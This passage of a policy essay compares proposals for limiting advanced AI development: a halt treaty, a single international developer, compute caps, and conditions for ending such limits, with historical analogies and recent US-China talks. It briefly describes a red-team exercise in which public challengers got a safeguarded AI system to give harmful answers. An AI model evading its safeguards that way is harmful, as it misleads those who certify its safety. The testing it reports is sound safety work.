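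A third approach is to have only one developer. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an international institution that would be the only one allowed to train models using more than 10^24 operations. It would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and expand them only after proving them safe. Members would share the benefits, starting with scientific discoveries. They concede that a single institution might innovate more slowly than many competing groups. They also cite the Manhattan Project as evidence that a large project can keep its secrets, but it is a poor example because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed its secrets to the Soviet Union.

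Other proposals concentrate on hardware. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposed an early moratorium based partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Its threshold was 10^21 operations, a thousandth of the limit in MIRI's draft. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes a "pause button" that combines computing limits built into chips, licences that chips need to operate, and quotas on chip production. Governments could use these tools to enforce any of the other agreements.

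| Proposal | What it forbids | Who must join | Enforcement | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (MIRI's draft) | Training above 10^24 operations, and research towards superintelligence | United States and China first, then as many states as possible | Inspections, sanctions, force as a last resort | No date; the council must agree |
| Conditional treaty (Scholefield and colleagues) | Developing models that auditors find too risky | At least the United States and China | National governments stop the developer | No date; a pause depends on the auditors' judgement |
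| Single developer (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Training above 10^24 operations by anyone else | A first group of states, with membership open to all | Cloud companies refuse large runs; export controls on chips | No date |
| Compute pause (*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*) | Training above a threshold, perhaps 10^25 at first | All states, ideally | Limits in chips, licences, production quotas | Temporary, with no fixed length |

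### Why a pause alone is control

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size and guns of warships, including types that nobody had built yet. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and the treaty ended two years later. In 1937 Japan began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice as heavy as the treaty had allowed. The treaty restrained the naval race for about 14 years but did not remove the reasons for it.

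A limit on AI could leave a worse problem when it lapses. Suppose governments cap training for five years but research continues, and efficiency triples each year. When the cap ends, a developer can get 3^5, or 243, times as much out of the same chips as when the cap began. If the cap slows research so that efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the gain is still about eightfold. This is one reason MIRI's draft also restricts research. Finke assumes that governments would raise the cap in steps, which would at least avoid releasing all the accumulated progress at once.

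A pause can contribute to a lasting solution if people use the time to find one. MIRI's draft suggests several conditions for lifting its limits: alignment researchers with years of proven success, agreement that their methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and an internationally monitored development project. The first two would show that somebody could build superintelligence safely, but the other two are permanent measures against people who might build it unsafely. So even if every condition were met, governments would have to keep enforcing controls, as they would under a permanent ban.

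Defences might do more, because they could protect people even from a developer who ignored every rule. If they prevented serious damage, a few holdouts would matter much less. MIRI's draft argues that defence cannot be relied on, because some technologies, such as biological weapons, favour the attacker. Attackers may also have a temporary advantage where defenders can eventually win, as when an AI system finds software faults before anyone has repaired them. This is a strong objection to relying on defences alone, especially against superintelligence. But safe methods do not stop a reckless developer, so without good defences governments would have to keep watching for one. Ending the danger would probably require both safe methods and good defences.

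### Finke's exit conditions

Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate and the ozone layer. Some had a fixed duration and nearly all let members leave, but none set criteria for deciding that the whole treaty was no longer needed. A treaty with only an end date can expire while the danger remains, as New START did.

He judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit by four criteria:

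- Accuracy: the condition is met only when the risk has really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate the result.
- Preservation of sovereignty: a state can still leave if its own view of the risks and benefits changes.
- Verifiability: all parties can tell whether the condition has been met.
- Precedent: earlier agreements have used something similar successfully.

This is also his order of importance, for states that fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He grades the options as follows:

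| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
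| Conditions to be specified later | Not applicable | High | Not applicable | Medium |

Preparedness, which includes safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only option with high accuracy, but it is hard to define. Finke describes an experiment in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened a system to public challenge, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Governments that had accepted the first result as proof of safety would have relaxed the limit too early.

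The other options can be manipulated or blocked. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause AI incidents on purpose. If the limit could end only after a global project began, any state essential to the project could keep the limit in force by staying out.

Finke therefore recommends putting the limit in place first and settling the exit conditions later. A new organisation would have five years to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could leave with four months' notice after extraordinary events. This provision is mainly for cases where a country outside the agreement begins to catch up.

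The weakness of this plan is that a government wanting the limit to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse an extension. Under MIRI's draft, the limits continue unless the United States and China agree to relax them. That protects better against a premature end, but a state may be reluctant to join an agreement that its rival can prolong indefinitely, so Finke's short term would probably attract more members.

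### What certification can establish

Countries could stop vaccinating against smallpox because independent commissions had confirmed that it was gone. By Finke's criteria, that test was accurate and verifiable, and it left the final decision to each country.

An AI agreement could also appoint independent commissions that included sceptics, but their task would be harder. Smallpox commissions checked whether the virus was still spreading, whereas an AI commission would have to predict the behaviour of systems that developers had not yet been allowed to build.

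The malaria campaign is a closer parallel to judging AI by its incidents. Sri Lanka's very low case count in 1963 showed that spraying worked, but not that the country could stop. Similarly, a low number of accidents under a cap on AI would be weak evidence of what more capable systems would do after it was lifted. Malaria programmes at least tested whether spraying was still needed by stopping it in one area and watching for three years, and they could start again if necessary. Governments could raise a compute cap gradually in the same way, but only if an accident at each step would be small enough to recover from.

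Certification can also be correct but miss part of the threat. Wild type 2 polio had disappeared by 2016, but virus from the vaccine remained. In AI, a commission might correctly find that the leading companies' methods were safe but overlook a less careful developer with a stolen or published model.

### The case against a moratorium

If more capable AI would speed up medical research, some patients would die during a long halt while waiting for treatments it could have found. MIRI's draft would preserve part of the benefit of AI by letting people keep using current models and develop narrow systems, such as self-driving cars. The draft also acknowledges that a halt would give up the American lead in AI, impose losses on industry and financial markets, and put secrets at risk during inspections.

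MIRI answers that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these costs. That figure is not enough to settle the matter, because what counts is how far a halt would reduce the risk. If governments kept to it, the risk might fall from 10% to 2%. If it mainly drove the work into secret military laboratories, the risk might fall only to 9%, and people would have given up much the same benefits for an eighth of the improvement. (These figures are only an illustration.)

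Critics also fear that the agreement would concentrate power. Two governments would control the rules for everyone else, and officials could track where AI researchers worked. MIRI replies that without a halt, between one and ten people might control a superintelligence. This is a serious answer for anyone who expects a company to build a controllable superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks that unlikely would see a new system of surveillance with little in return. A single developer would concentrate power even more, and Finke notes that it could become powerful relative to any one of its member states.

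The hardest objection is that a limit helps whoever breaks it. MIRI's draft estimates that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without the rest of the world, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. The draft therefore relies on enforcement, but its voting rules weaken enforcement against the United States and China, where it matters most. Any council member can veto a surprise inspection, so either country could block one on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services and all the data that the technical body collects. Military action is also a much less credible threat against a nuclear-armed state than against a small one.

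MIRI suggests further safeguards for the two main powers, such as switches that would let each permanently disable the other's clusters. The switches would discourage cheating, but governments would have to trust that neither a rival nor a hacker would use them for another purpose.

### How far governments have moved

Tens of thousands of people have signed an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It does not specify who would decide whether these conditions for lifting the prohibition had been met. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind agreed at the World Economic Forum in early 2026 that they would prefer a slower pace, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. In September,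 Dario Amodei of Anthropic renewed the call for a slowdown, and the White House reached a voluntary accord with AI companies.

The United States and China have begun to talk about advanced AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported in September that the two governments had agreed to hold a first meeting by November. On 10 November the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. They had also agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), but Bessent did not say whether it was working yet, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability*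 (2026).

MIRI's draft includes a possible six-stage path from today's politics to the safe development of superintelligence. The first two stages consist of declarations, shared information, communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and the third adds binding limits. The American–Chinese dialogue covers a few items from the first two stages, and nothing Bessent described would restrict what either country may train. President Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.
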